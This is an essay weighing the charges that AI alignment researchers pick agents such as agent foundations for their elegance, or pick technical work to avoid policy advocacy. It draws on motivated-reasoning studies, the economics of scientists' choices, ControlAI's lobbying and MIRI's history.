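# Motives in the choice of AI alignment research: intellectual appeal, escape and bias

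## What are the two sides accusing each other of?

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers pursue many alignment agendas, lines of research that each have their own account of the problem and of how the work would help solve it. People who back one agenda often think the others waste scarce talent. They argue partly about evidence and odds of success, and partly about motive. Each side explains the other's choice of research by what the other side enjoys or stands to lose.

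### The research in dispute

Prosaic alignment is research on AI systems built with today's methods, mostly by experiment. The word comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Ngo (2026) recounts in *What just happened?* that Christiano wrote about "prosaic AGI", a general AI built without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. The best-known prosaic project is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters mark a model's answers as better or worse, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer the raters liked. RLHF works well on current models. Ngo cites OpenAI's report that its raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model with more than 100 times as many parameters.

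The known weakness of training on human ratings is that the raters have to be able to tell good answers from bad. Aschenbrenner (2023) gave the example of a future model that proposes a plan too complicated for any human to check for illegal steps, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. Prosaic researchers mostly expect to overcome this with more work of a similar kind. The 2026 essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* calls for ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and intent-following, and rejects the idea that alignment lacks only "one clever idea".

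Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agency and rational choice are, meant to support alignment. One of its projects is Löbian cooperation. Two programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. Each program can read the other's code and follows the same rule: cooperate if you can prove that the other will cooperate with you, otherwise betray. Both programs cooperate, although the rule looks circular because each program seems to be waiting for the other. To see why, write P for "both programs cooperate" and □P for "there is a proof of P". Anyone who reads the code can prove that □P → P, because if a proof of P existed, both programs (given unlimited time to search) would find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is that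 whenever □P → P is provable, P itself is provable, so there is a proof for both programs to find.

That argument doesn't depend on how anyone builds the programs, and practitioners prefer it that way. *Agent foundations*, an essay by one of them, describes the subject as independent of any particular physical medium, so researchers don't need to interact directly with "reality". The essay also acknowledges that outsiders keep asking which experiments the field plans to run, and that these conversations go badly for both sides.

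A moonshot is an alignment agenda with a small chance of success but a very large payoff. People usually count agent foundations as one, but a moonshot can also start from today's neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a project to formalize explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, in order to detect when a new input might make it behave abnormally. ARC's researchers reject an algorithm once they can think of any plausible way it could eventually fail, which lets them discard most candidates on paper. They concede that they may miss methods that would work only because of some structure in realistic models. ARC does not estimate the project's odds of success or call it a moonshot. Aschenbrenner doubted the project and wrote of "galaxy-brained math proofs". He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and crude tricks.

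The camps overlap more than these labels suggest. Ngo is excited about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that companies would build anyway. Some people have also changed their minds as the technology changed. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One of them, Evan Hubinger, defended the early theoretical work, arguing that no capable general-purpose models then existed to experiment on, but he thought that by the time of the interview the best work was all empirical.

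### Five charges

Two of the charges are against theorists, meaning here researchers who work on or defend theoretical moonshots such as agent foundations. The charge of intellectual appeal is that theorists pick problems for their elegance and then persuade themselves that these are the problems that matter. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made a broad version of this charge when she told McLean that people in AI safety had convinced themselves that the best way to save the world was to "do the work that I also happen to find fun and interesting".

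The charge of escape is that technical work lets people avoid the awkward work of persuading politicians and the public. Alfour (2026) makes this charge at length in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*. He started a campaign at the advocacy group ControlAI to brief lawmakers about the risk of human extinction from AI. He reports that when he explains the plan, people in the AI safety community nod along and then bring up a pet idea that doesn't involve carrying it out.

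The other three charges are aimed at skeptics, people who think moonshots deserve few or no resources. One is that skeptics defer to AI companies' incentives by favoring research that lets the companies keep building. Three of McLean's interviewees complained that the AI safety community is too cozy with the leading companies, whose safety researchers may want their employer to build general AI first. Ngo writes of "extremely motivated reasoning" inside those companies about what would have happened without their alignment work.

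Status-quo bias is a preference for the current state or course because it is current. The accusation is that skeptics treat today's methods and institutions as a baseline and demand proof only from the alternatives. Ngo makes a similar point, without using the term, when he writes that a desire to stay inside existing networks of power and money often limits people's openness to other approaches.

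The last charge is that skeptics turn down a small chance of a very large benefit because they dislike probable failure, regardless of expected value. Skeptics give other reasons. Ajeya Cotra told McLean that testing models from the outside could get the field perhaps 85% of what it needs, while reverse-engineering their internals might get to 100% only after breakthroughs for which there is probably no time. She was comparing two kinds of work on existing models, so her argument is at most loosely related to the case against agent foundations. Her claim is about how much time is available, and whether it is right doesn't depend on how she feels about failure.

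The charges of intellectual appeal and escape fit prosaic researchers about as well as they fit theorists. Alfour's examples of pet ideas are evaluations, which test what a model can and will do, and interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Both consist largely of experiments on existing systems. Elmore complained of an unconscious wish for the solution to be *technical*, a complaint that applies to an engineer who tunes RLHF as much as to a logician. Experiments can also be absorbing. Aschenbrenner compared trying to reverse-engineer neural networks to doing particle physics to make a reactor safe, two hours before someone starts it.

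Aschenbrenner's comparison is rude about the research but makes no claim about why anyone does it, and these two kinds of criticism are worth keeping apart. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, another 2026 essay, argues that additional effort does more good in advocacy than in research. It cites a count in which industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society had. A reader can check that figure, or dispute the conclusion drawn from it, without asking what researchers enjoy. Alfour recommends something similar but also offers an explanation of why some people do otherwise. One commenter replied that Alfour first had to show that his campaign was working better than their projects.

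### Motivated reasoning

Several of these charges rest on the idea of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning biased by what the reasoner wants to conclude, usually without their awareness. In the classic account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed a large body of experiments and argued that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed.

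On her account, the wish steers a person's search through memory. Someone who wants to believe they will do well academically recalls more of their past successes than their failures. They may also come up with a new theory of why their personality suits them to study. Each step looks reasonable to them. They do not notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind, and might even have let them justify the opposite conclusion.

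One of the experiments shows that wanting a trait changes how people see themselves, but only within limits. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong selected extraverts and introverts, then led some of each to believe that extraversion was beneficial and others that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts rated themselves as more extraverted when they believed extraversion was beneficial. But in every condition the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. In a related study, people who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall their own introverted behavior, which is fairly direct evidence that wanting to be introverted had biased their memory search.

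Researchers who give a good argument for their agenda may still be engaged in motivated reasoning, since motivated reasoners also produce respectable arguments. It also seems to follow that wishes influence beliefs most when there is little evidence, and there is very little evidence about which agenda will align a future AI system.

However, Kunda also took seriously an old objection to the idea of motivated reasoning. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible, even if they had no wish to reach them. A mathematician who thinks that alignment needs mathematics may be generalizing from a career in which mathematics kept working. Kunda replied by citing experiments in which people shifted their attitudes only when they were emotionally aroused and could not attribute the arousal to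 anything else, which is hard to explain by prior beliefs alone. An essay about a rival's research agenda has no such control. Many of the experiments also asked people to judge their own traits or somebody they expected to date, which is quite different from choosing a career.

### One researcher, four explanations

Suppose a logician named Ines has offers from an agent foundations group and a policy institute, and she takes the first. A critic says she chose theory because she likes proofs. Even if that is true, it could describe four different situations.

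It could be a case of distorted belief. Suppose Ines is estimating how likely agent foundations is to help with alignment. She remembers elegant ideas that turned out to matter enormously, such as Turing machines and expected utility theory, but not the elegant ideas that went nowhere, and she puts the chance at 1 in 20. If she found proofs tedious, she would have put it at 1 in 500 on the same evidence. This is Kunda's phenomenon, and it is an error of reasoning because her estimate depends on how much she likes proofs, which has no bearing on whether the estimate is true.

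Ines's attention may instead be skewed. She reads decision theory every evening and has never opened a policy report. Her beliefs about decision theory are well supported, and if someone asks how it compares with policy work, she says she doesn't know. She may be missing something important, but she has drawn no bad inference. She would be drawing one if she took her own ignorance of good policy work as evidence that there is none. Kunda made a similar distinction in her review, which leaves out studies in which motives only affect which people or information someone wants to observe, unless those choices reveal biased reasoning.

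In a third version the explanation is a selection effect, a pattern produced by who enters, stays or gets funding, which needs no bias in any individual. Imagine 1,000 newcomers who each make an honest estimate of the chance that agent foundations will succeed. The estimates scatter around 2%, and the 50 most hopeful people, who average 8%, go into the field. Ines is one of them. Anyone who then polls the theorists will hear 8% and may suspect wishful thinking, although no wish has affected any of the estimates. (Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), uses selection to explain the popularity of prosaic work.)

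Finally, Ines may have an openly held preference, saying that she doubts her work will help with the AI systems companies are now building but does it because she loves it. An early contributor to agent foundations said much the same in a comment on *What just happened?*, writing that the field has little connection to aligning such systems, that it is "only" an extremely fun field, and that whether it deserves money or prestige is for someone else to decide. A funder with an alignment budget might reasonably decline to pay for such work, but Ines has no mistaken belief to correct.

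So only the distorted belief is an error of reasoning. Skewed attention can still leave a better option unexamined, and a selection effect can badly mislead an outsider who asks people in the field what they think of it. All four look the same to an observer, who sees only a person who likes proofs doing proofs.

The same goes for a skeptic. An engineer at an AI company who dismisses agent foundations may be reasoning toward the conclusion that suits her employer. Or she may never have read any of it, or the company may have hired her because she already held that view. She may just like running experiments and say so.

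People who make the charges often move between these explanations within a page. Alfour describes his "Spectre" as a dynamic that emerged from people's fears, from a community that rewards over-clever plans, and from the self-interest of those entangled with AI companies. Some of that is a claim about selection, but he also accuses people of distorted belief when he writes of "rationalisations". A reader who works on evaluations cannot easily tell which of the two charges to answer.

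### Who judges the work before the results are in

The motives of alignment researchers matter largely because their research mostly doesn't produce quick and clear results. RLHF gives results on today's models, but its hard test will come with systems whose work humans can no longer check. Agent foundations research involves no experiments, and ARC discards most of its candidate algorithms without implementing them. A funder choosing between such projects this year may wait many years to learn whether the choice was right, and a student choosing a first research topic is in the same position with less information.

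Both therefore rely on the judgment of people who already work in the field, whose careers, friendships and sometimes company shares depend on the answer. Their judgments are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Four of McLean's interviewees thought that many in AI safety defer too readily to a few leading figures, and one of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that plenty of people defer without realizing it.

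McLean's own interviews show how easily a group of experts judging a research field can be unrepresentative. Many of the 17 experts he interviewed criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization most closely associated with agent foundations. He approached several people at MIRI, but none was available, and he warns that the sample also lacks others who share their views. A newcomer who read these interviews to assess agent foundations would hear mostly from people who had chosen to work on something else.

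## Are theorists drawn to problems because they are elegant?

Some theorists are drawn to problems for their elegance, and at least one has said so. The charge of intellectual appeal also includes the claim that this taste distorts their judgment of what matters, which is much harder to establish.

Several well-known complaints about theory sound like this charge but don't mention motives. Aschenbrenner made his 2023 remark about galaxy-brained proofs because he expected more from experiment than from theory, and he had nothing against the people involved. He called Christiano, who then ran ARC, the most respected alignment researcher in most circles, and he was very excited about ARC's other project, which tested what existing models could do. The testing team has since become a separate organization, METR, while ARC has continued the theory.

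Nine of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* worried that the field leans too heavily on theoretical arguments. Their objections were mostly about the methods and results of theoretical work rather than what theorists enjoy. Alex Turner complained about loose analogies and about long chains of reasoning that fail if any step is wrong. Two interviewees thought MIRI had relied too much on idealized agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly rational agent that would need unlimited computing power. Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought that past theory-only projects hadn't worked that well and expected the same of the current ones.

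Elmore is the exception. She accused people of favoring work they found fun, and she also recalled hearing AI safety people complain that too many irrational newcomers were arriving and that the field was less fun than it used to be. This is hearsay, and it's about the people in the field as much as the research, but it suggests that fun was part of what drew some of them.

### Two admissions

Vladimir Slepnev is almost certainly the early contributor who called agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field. In that comment, under Ngo's retrospective, the contributor mentions that the paper on Löbian cooperation cites him for its main result. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) is that paper, and it credits the first proof to Slepnev, who had written it up in an unpublished draft.

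Slepnev is a good witness in some ways, because he did some of the field's best-known work and gains nothing by playing down its usefulness. But his comment gives the charge only limited support, since it reveals an openly held preference and not a distorted belief, and he speaks only for himself. Ngo's history points the other way. He was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety and took it up only two years ago, without a strong mathematical background, because of arguments about where the alignment field had gone wrong. His account is also a self-report, so it should count as evidence if Slepnev's does, though Ngo adds that readers could see him as promoting his own line of work.

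Slepnev's comment does show that these problems can keep a very able person interested even if he doubts they'll be useful. That weakens one argument people might make for the field, that so many clever people wouldn't work on something unless they thought it was promising.

Another comment in the thread, quite possibly also by Slepnev, describes joining MIRI as a research associate in the hope of doing decision theory math. The writer found less of the math they liked than they had expected, and was overwhelmed by a great many emails about saving the world. They left the program later that year. We can't tell from one departure whether this was typical, but if it was, the institute would have tended to lose the people who came just for the math and keep the ones who cared about the mission, which is roughly the opposite of what the critics suppose.

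The second admission, which is closer to the charge, comes from a former supporter of agent foundations, in a comment on Wentworth's essay. Early arguments about AI risk, the commenter writes, relied on analogies with evolution and on simplifying assumptions, such as that an AI has infinite computing power or that a strict boundary separates its decision-making from the outside world. Then neural networks took over. They run on finite computing power, researchers can probe and alter their insides, and their behavior doesn't reduce to decision theory. Many researchers stayed with agent foundations anyway. The commenter thinks this is because it's fun to speculate about, while experiments involve drudgery, and admits to having given it up later than they should have for the same reason. The commenter also suspects a sunk-cost effect, because people drawn into the field by game-theoretic arguments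 would have had to admit that they might have wasted their time.

This person says that enjoyment delayed their change of mind. I'm wary of relying too heavily on this account, if only because converts have a new position to defend, and attributing their old view to enjoyment lets them avoid asking whether the old arguments were any good.

The premise is also in dispute. Someone asked in reply whether the commenter and Wentworth meant the same thing by alignment, since Wentworth is concerned with AI systems that could outsmart everyone, and studying today's models can't yet settle how such systems will behave. Theorists also often assume unlimited computing power for convenience, not because they predict it. Barasz and colleagues let the search for proofs run without limit to keep the mathematics tidy, and they point out that versions with a length limit also work, although the programs would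 often be very inefficient.

### How enjoyment could steer the work

A theorist may find out within days whether a proof works, but it could take decades to learn whether the proof helps anyone control a superhuman AI. Someone choosing between two research problems therefore knows a lot about which is more satisfying and very little about which is more useful. Enjoyment can decide the choice without any self-deception, because it is the consideration they know more about.

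The work that followed Slepnev's proof shows how one satisfying problem can lead to the next. The rule "cooperate if you can prove that the other program will cooperate with you" is called FairBot. Barasz and colleagues noticed that FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although FairBot would do better to betray it. So they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and will betray DefectBot, a program that always betrays. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot betrays CooperateBot.

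FairBot should pass the second test, because it will never find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. But PrudentBot can prove this only by assuming that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, since inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Gödel showed that those axioms, if consistent, can't prove their own consistency. PrudentBot therefore has to run the second test in a slightly stronger system, which adds the consistency of the first system as an axiom. With that change, it cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

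Many people find this sort of thing delightful. It also raised the question of whether any program of this type is the best possible one. The authors ran into several obstacles in answering it and ended with a list of open problems. Two of them wrote software to check the results. At every stage they could tell fairly quickly whether they had succeeded, and no stage depended on how any real AI system behaves. The paper's introduction presents it as a contribution to game theory and decision theory, so this is no criticism of it. But a researcher who set out to align AI could follow a series of questions like this for ten years without learning whether it was bringing them closer to that goal.

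Praise can have the same effect. Another early result from this circle was about defining truth in probabilistic logic. Ngo reports that a logic professor called it groundbreaking and thought it should be in every logic textbook. That is good evidence of its quality as logic, but a logic professor has no special insight into whether it will help with AI.

Ngo thinks something like this has happened in machine learning. He writes that until recently, almost all theory of reinforcement learning (training by reward) dealt with the "tabular" case, in which a program stores a separate entry for every situation it might encounter. Theorists could prove more about that case, although it is unrealistically simple.

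His retrospective also includes a recollection by Rif Saurous, a graduate student in Tomaso Poggio's lab at MIT from 1997 to 2002. The lab favored methods whose training problems were convex, which roughly means that a program can improve step by step without getting stuck short of the best solution. These methods had better theory and were easy to train, and Saurous says the group let the two advantages reinforce each other. The group more or less explicitly dismissed the idea that neural networks were the way forward, and about ten years later the success of neural networks showed how wrong the group had been.

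This is the closest thing in the debate to a documented case of what critics of agent foundations fear, but taste wasn't the only cause. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used to visit the lab and show impressive results, but whenever its members tried to replicate his work, their networks failed to train. Their own methods performed better than anything else they had, so a group with no feeling for mathematical beauty might well have made the same choice.

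### What scientists will give up for their research

Outside AI, the economist Scott Stern asked in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) whether researchers accept lower pay in return for being able to do science. Comparing salaries across people doesn't answer this, because the most able researchers may get both more money and more freedom. Suppose one biologist can earn $90,000 at a company that forbids publishing or $80,000 at one that allows it, while a more sought-after colleague can earn $120,000 or $110,000 for the same choice. If the first takes the job that forbids publishing and the second takes the one that allows it, comparing their salaries would suggest that being allowed to publish raises pay by $20,000, although each would have to give up $10,000 for it.

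Stern got around the problem by comparing the multiple job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists received. Offers that involved more science paid less. This result held when he left out academic jobs, but it depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person.

Many scientists probably value doing science enough to accept lower pay for it. Enjoyment may not be the only reason, since publishing also builds a reputation that could raise a biologist's later salary. These biologists were choosing between employers, so their choices are weak evidence about whether a scientist will take an elegant topic over a useful one.

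Kyle Myers (2020) came closer to that question in *The Elasticity of Science*, which estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes invites applications on a topic it has chosen. As ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* explains, he measured how closely the wording of each scientist's earlier abstracts matched that of each invitation. A poor match meant that the scientist would have to move further from their earlier work to apply.

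Even small moves were expensive. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers described a move of that size as qualitatively small. The published abstract gives no figure, only "a substantial amount of funding".

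This could reflect the difficulty of changing topics as well as scientists' love of their current ones. A scientist who switches may have to learn new techniques, buy new equipment and build a new reputation, which could deter even someone bored with the old topic. In his lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) lists his own study and Stern's together under "preferences and adjustment costs". Likewise, a logician might stay in agent foundations after the arguments have turned against it, whether or not she finds proofs beautiful, because moving to policy would mean giving up years of training.

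Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, says that high switching costs don't directly imply that science is going wrong, although they may trap scientists in poor lines of research. He worries about scientists who choose ideas that are easy to fund, which in alignment could as easily be experiments as theorems. He also knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let a scientist change the focus of a laboratory. A funder who believes that theorists are stuck could offer one.

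### Is elegance a sign of truth?

A theorist can accept everything so far and still reasonably reply that elegance is worth following because deep theories tend to have it. Ngo made a version of this argument when a commenter asked why he thought so highly of results like Löbian cooperation. The commenter expected intelligence to be too complicated for a theory like those in physics, unless the theory made absurd simplifications. Even studying human intelligence more closely seemed more relevant to the commenter.

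Ngo asked whether the commenter would have said the same of physics before Newton, of life before Darwin, or of mathematical thought before Turing. He argued that the greatest theories are so elegant that almost nobody beforehand could imagine the world being that simple. A subject therefore looks messy to almost everyone until someone finds the theory, and it's hard to tell whether it is messy or just not yet understood.

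This is a strong reply to someone who is confident that no such theory exists, but a much weaker reason to expect one, because everybody on Ngo's list succeeded. The history of science also has plenty of elegant theories that failed. In 1596 Kepler proposed that the five regular solids, nested between spheres, fix the spacing of the planets. There are exactly five such solids, which gives six spheres, one for each planet then known. The distances came out roughly right, but the match was a coincidence. In the nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, suggested that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, with a different knot for each element, but the ether does not exist. The simplest grand unified theory of the 1970s combined three of the forces of nature into one symmetry and predicted that protons decay, at a rate that experiments then ruled out.

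Nobody has a full count of such failures, and without one the list of successes is little help in estimating the odds. If history contains one failed elegant theory for every successful one, an elegant theory has a 50% chance of success. If it contains 20, the chance is a bit under 5%. Newton, Darwin and Turing would be on the list of successes in both cases. Even 5% would be excellent odds for a moonshot, so survivorship bias doesn't refute Ngo's case. But the case needs an estimate of the odds, and a true theory of intelligence would still have to be of some use for alignment.

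Ngo acknowledges that betting on messiness was not a mistake in some fields. Machine translation is an awkward example for him because it is close to AI. Researchers spent decades writing grammatical rules, and systems that learned from huge amounts of text overtook them. His best answer would probably be that a translation system only has to work, and people can check whether it does. If nobody can check a superhuman AI's work, some understanding of why it behaves as it does may matter much more.

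Another commenter objected that engineers had built steam engines more than a century before there was a science of thermodynamics, so perhaps theorists need working machines to study first. Someone else pointed out that James Watt's engine drew on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat, but granted that Black was more of an experimentalist than a theorist in the modern sense. Newton and Darwin also had many observations to work from. Turing is the best precedent for agent foundations, since he worked out what a computer could do in principle before anyone had built an electronic one.

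People can't always tell whether a theory will matter, even once it exists. A further comment compares John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book on game theory with the work of Thomas Schelling. A reviewer at the time thought posterity might rank the book among the major scientific achievements of the half-century. Schelling saw himself as more of a practitioner and used almost none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's formal methods, but the commenter thinks his work has proved more fruitful. Yet von Neumann is also on Ngo's list of successes, for his part in expected utility theory, so how well elegance did in this case depends on which part of his work one looks at.

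### When appeal would mislead

Enjoyment does harm only if it draws people to problems that are less useful than what they would otherwise have worked on. Suppose a year of competent work on agent foundations is worth 1 unit of progress on alignment and a year of competent work on evaluations is worth 3. If Ines, the logician with two job offers, picks agent foundations because she likes proofs, alignment loses 2 units of progress a year. But if she would be only a third as productive at evaluations, because she is bored or has the wrong training, nothing is lost. And if the two values are reversed, her taste leads her to the more useful work.

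Theorists have so little evidence about which agenda will work that they can easily end up choosing by taste, even though one agenda may be many times more useful than another. Nobody can then tell how much more useful a different choice would have been.

The critics' strongest argument is therefore about usefulness. The commenter who gave up agent foundations also argued that its theoretical results couldn't be put into practice even if they were accurate. If that's right, agent foundations is a poor choice for anyone who wants to align AI, whether or not they find it elegant. Ngo, by contrast, thinks that much of what passes for practical alignment research has sped up AI development, and that agent foundations is the only branch of alignment research he can recommend without reservation. Commenters asked him why a deep theory of intelligence wouldn't also speed up AI development. He replied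 that he had some intuitions about why it would help alignment more, but that this was a deep gap in his argument that he still had to bridge.

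## Is technical research a way of avoiding policy work?

Ngo recommends agent foundations without reservation, but Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, thinks no technical field deserves that much confidence. In 2024 he said that researchers who want to help humanity have "a strong drive" to find an area of work that is definitely helpful, so that they don't have to think about corporate ethics or geopolitics. Critch thinks there is no such area, because the effect of an idea depends on who uses it. An AI that does what its user intends can help that user build a dangerous AI. Companies use alignment advances almost at once in their products and their own programming tools, so he expects nearly all such advances to bring powerful AI sooner.

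This is a mild version of the charge that technical research is a way of avoiding policy work. Critch wanted technical staff to work out who would use their results and for what, which they could do without changing projects. He didn't tell anyone to give up technical research, and he asked readers not to take his essay as an argument for or against any area of it. His evidence is about fifteen years of watching the debate and thousands of hours of conversation, which outsiders can't check.

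One reader replied that Critch's conclusion depends on which danger someone fears most. If an AI that nobody can steer is a much greater danger than an AI that obeys the wrong people, then research on steering is helpful on average. Somebody who believes this can reasonably do the research without a theory of who will use it. They neglect politics because of a forecast, which may be wrong, rather than a desire to avoid policy work.

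Alfour's version is harsher. He thinks lawmakers need little persuading about the risk of extinction, because they want to stay alive like everyone else, but most of them have never heard of it. So ControlAI sends them cold emails, briefs those who answer and asks them to act. In a little over a year, it briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation. Meanwhile, Alfour writes, the AI safety community kept finding something else for each kind of person to do. Engineers could join a company's safety department or an evaluations group, philanthropists could fund either, and people interested in policy could join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to policymakers.

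Alfour argues that people avoid saying something alarming, in plain words, to strangers who might think them mad. His criticism includes think tanks because people can avoid this in policy work as easily as in technical research. He admits that ControlAI itself used to run campaigns on other subjects, including deepfakes.

### Does the direct approach work?

The commenter who questioned Alfour's results counted 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650, among the 112 supporters. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The commenter looked up five of the MPs at random and found only one, Ben Lake, who had spoken about superintelligence. Another recent motion had attracted 33 MPs, which suggested to the commenter that a fair number of MPs dislike AI in general and will sign things that criticize it. Alfour had also mentioned two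 House of Lords debates in January 2026, but the Lords debate five to ten subjects every working day.

Alfour answered that he hadn't written an impact report. He said that experts had told him politicians couldn't hear about extinction, and that the experts were wrong. His numbers support that claim quite well, but they don't show that briefing lawmakers does more good than testing models. The accusation of avoidance depends on that comparison, because a person who turns down an option that isn't clearly better isn't avoiding anything. The head of CeSIA, a French group that does similar work, found the result impressive. Another commenter thought that lawmakers will sign a vague statement once they have the information, but would need real persuading to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money.

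Lake's speech is also awkward for Alfour because it is the best example of the campaign's influence, yet it relied on the kind of research that Alfour calls a distraction. According to the commenter who found it, Lake spent much of the speech on experiments in which Apollo, a group that evaluates AI models, had observed worrying behavior.

Alfour also asked readers who felt an urge to object to consider why those objections were their first thoughts. This makes his theory very hard to argue with, because even a correct objection, such as that a signature isn't a law, can be attributed to the Spectre's influence.

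### Three reasons for staying out of politics

Ines, the logician who turned down a policy institute, might have done so because she thinks policy matters but other people are better at it. If so, she should be pleased that they are doing it. She would tell a persuasive friend to take the institute's offer, want funders to support the institute, and help when it needed a logician.

A researcher who avoids policy work because she finds it unpleasant would probably avoid small tasks as well as the career. Her technical training is a good reason not to spend thirty years lobbying, but a poor reason to refuse one meeting with her own representative. Her explanations would also tend to change while her behavior stayed the same. She might say that lawmakers will never listen, and then, when some do, that listening achieves nothing.

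A third possibility is that she believes policy is unnecessary because alignment will turn out to be easy, or hopeless because no government can stop the race to build more powerful AI. If so, she would advise her friend against the institute too, and she should change her mind if governments begin to behave differently.

Alfour's best-known observation, that people nod along and then bring up a pet idea, doesn't help much in choosing among these explanations, because someone who believes in a division of labor would do the same. His experience with funders is more informative. He reports that while he was raising money, people often asked why they shouldn't fund a less problematic project. Funders don't have to write the cold emails, so neither a lack of political skill nor a dislike of making calls explains the question. They may have doubted that the campaign would work, or may not have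 wanted to be associated with it.

Critics can also exaggerate how much avoidance there is by defining the community too narrowly. Wentworth complained that alignment researchers look for clever ways to avoid the hard parts of the problem. A commenter replied that influencing policy was one of the hard things people on the forum avoided most, and someone else pointed out that the site is called the Alignment Forum. In a separate argument, another commenter made the same point more generally, that if the AI safety community means people who do technical alignment research, its members will by definition do technical research. A broader definition includes plenty of people in governance and public outreach.

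That commenter compared the situation to research on dangerous viruses. Some people have to invent secure laboratories and make them cheap, others have to persuade scientists to use them, and others have to argue that certain experiments shouldn't happen at all. Scientists in Wuhan have worked on potential pandemic viruses with inadequate precautions, but that doesn't mean the inventors of better laboratories wasted their time. The analogy is a good defense of having some people in each role, but we can't use it to decide how many each role needs. Alfour complains that far too few people are doing the arguing.

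### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Avoidance and honest disbelief are harder to tell apart than Ines's case suggests, because disliking a remedy can change what somebody believes. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) reported four studies of whether people doubt a problem more when they dislike the proposed solution. In the best known, an experiment on climate change, Republicans and Democrats read a statement about how much temperatures would rise this century, along with a policy for dealing with it. Some read about government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others read about a free-market approach, such as new green technology.

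Duke Today (2014) reported that 22% of Republicans accepted a statement about temperature when it was paired with regulation as the remedy, and 55% accepted the same statement when the remedy was the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. In a study about crime, however, it was supporters of gun control who showed the effect, judging violent break-ins to be less common when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Troy Campbell, one of the two psychologists, explained that a remedy can be more immediately threatening than the problem it is meant to solve.

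The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 people each, so the percentages are rough. Even if they were exact, they wouldn't justify much confidence about any individual. Of every 100 Republicans, 78 rejected the statement when the remedy was regulation. If the free-market remedy made nobody reject a statement they would otherwise have accepted, 33 of those 78 would have accepted the statement with that remedy, and 45 would have rejected it with either. So a critic who told a doubter "you only doubt this because you hate regulation" would have been wrong more often than right.

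The result also has an innocent reading. A person who sees a scientific claim next to a proposal for a new tax may suspect that the writer is exaggerating to get the tax. This inference about the source could be reasonable, and it would produce the same numbers.

Unlike these Republicans, researchers who dislike politics already accept the problem, and many of them think AI could kill everyone. If solution aversion affects them, it must affect some other belief, such as how likely governments are to act or how likely technical work is to succeed without government action. Campbell and Kay didn't test beliefs of that kind. They also studied solutions that conflict with people's ideology, as controls on computer chips would for a libertarian engineer. A shy mathematician who hates phone calls has a different reason to avoid policy work.

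One commenter on Alfour's essay resembles the engineer. They find the case for danger from AI quite solid but sometimes wonder whether it is absurd, because so many people think it is. They find the idea of helping to stop AI development repellent, because every way they can think of would need controls on hardware, software and perhaps private life. They still call it probably the least bad path. Their dislike of the remedy seems to have taken away their enthusiasm without much changing their beliefs. This is an openly held preference rather than the effect in the experiments.

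### MIRI gives up its main line of research

The most important test of the charge is the history of MIRI, which has changed course several times. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to alignment. From around 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in reasoning well and in preventing human extinction. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013, and in 2017 it began a new set of projects that involved much more engineering.

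In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. It wrote up its general views, argued with other researchers, and kept the Agent Foundations team at the same size.

In 2023, MIRI made its first objective an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. Public communication was to support that aim, and research continued at a lower priority. MIRI said it made the change because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also become more hopeful about governments and the public. Yudkowsky's article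 in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-visited page for a week, and the US Senate majority leader opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

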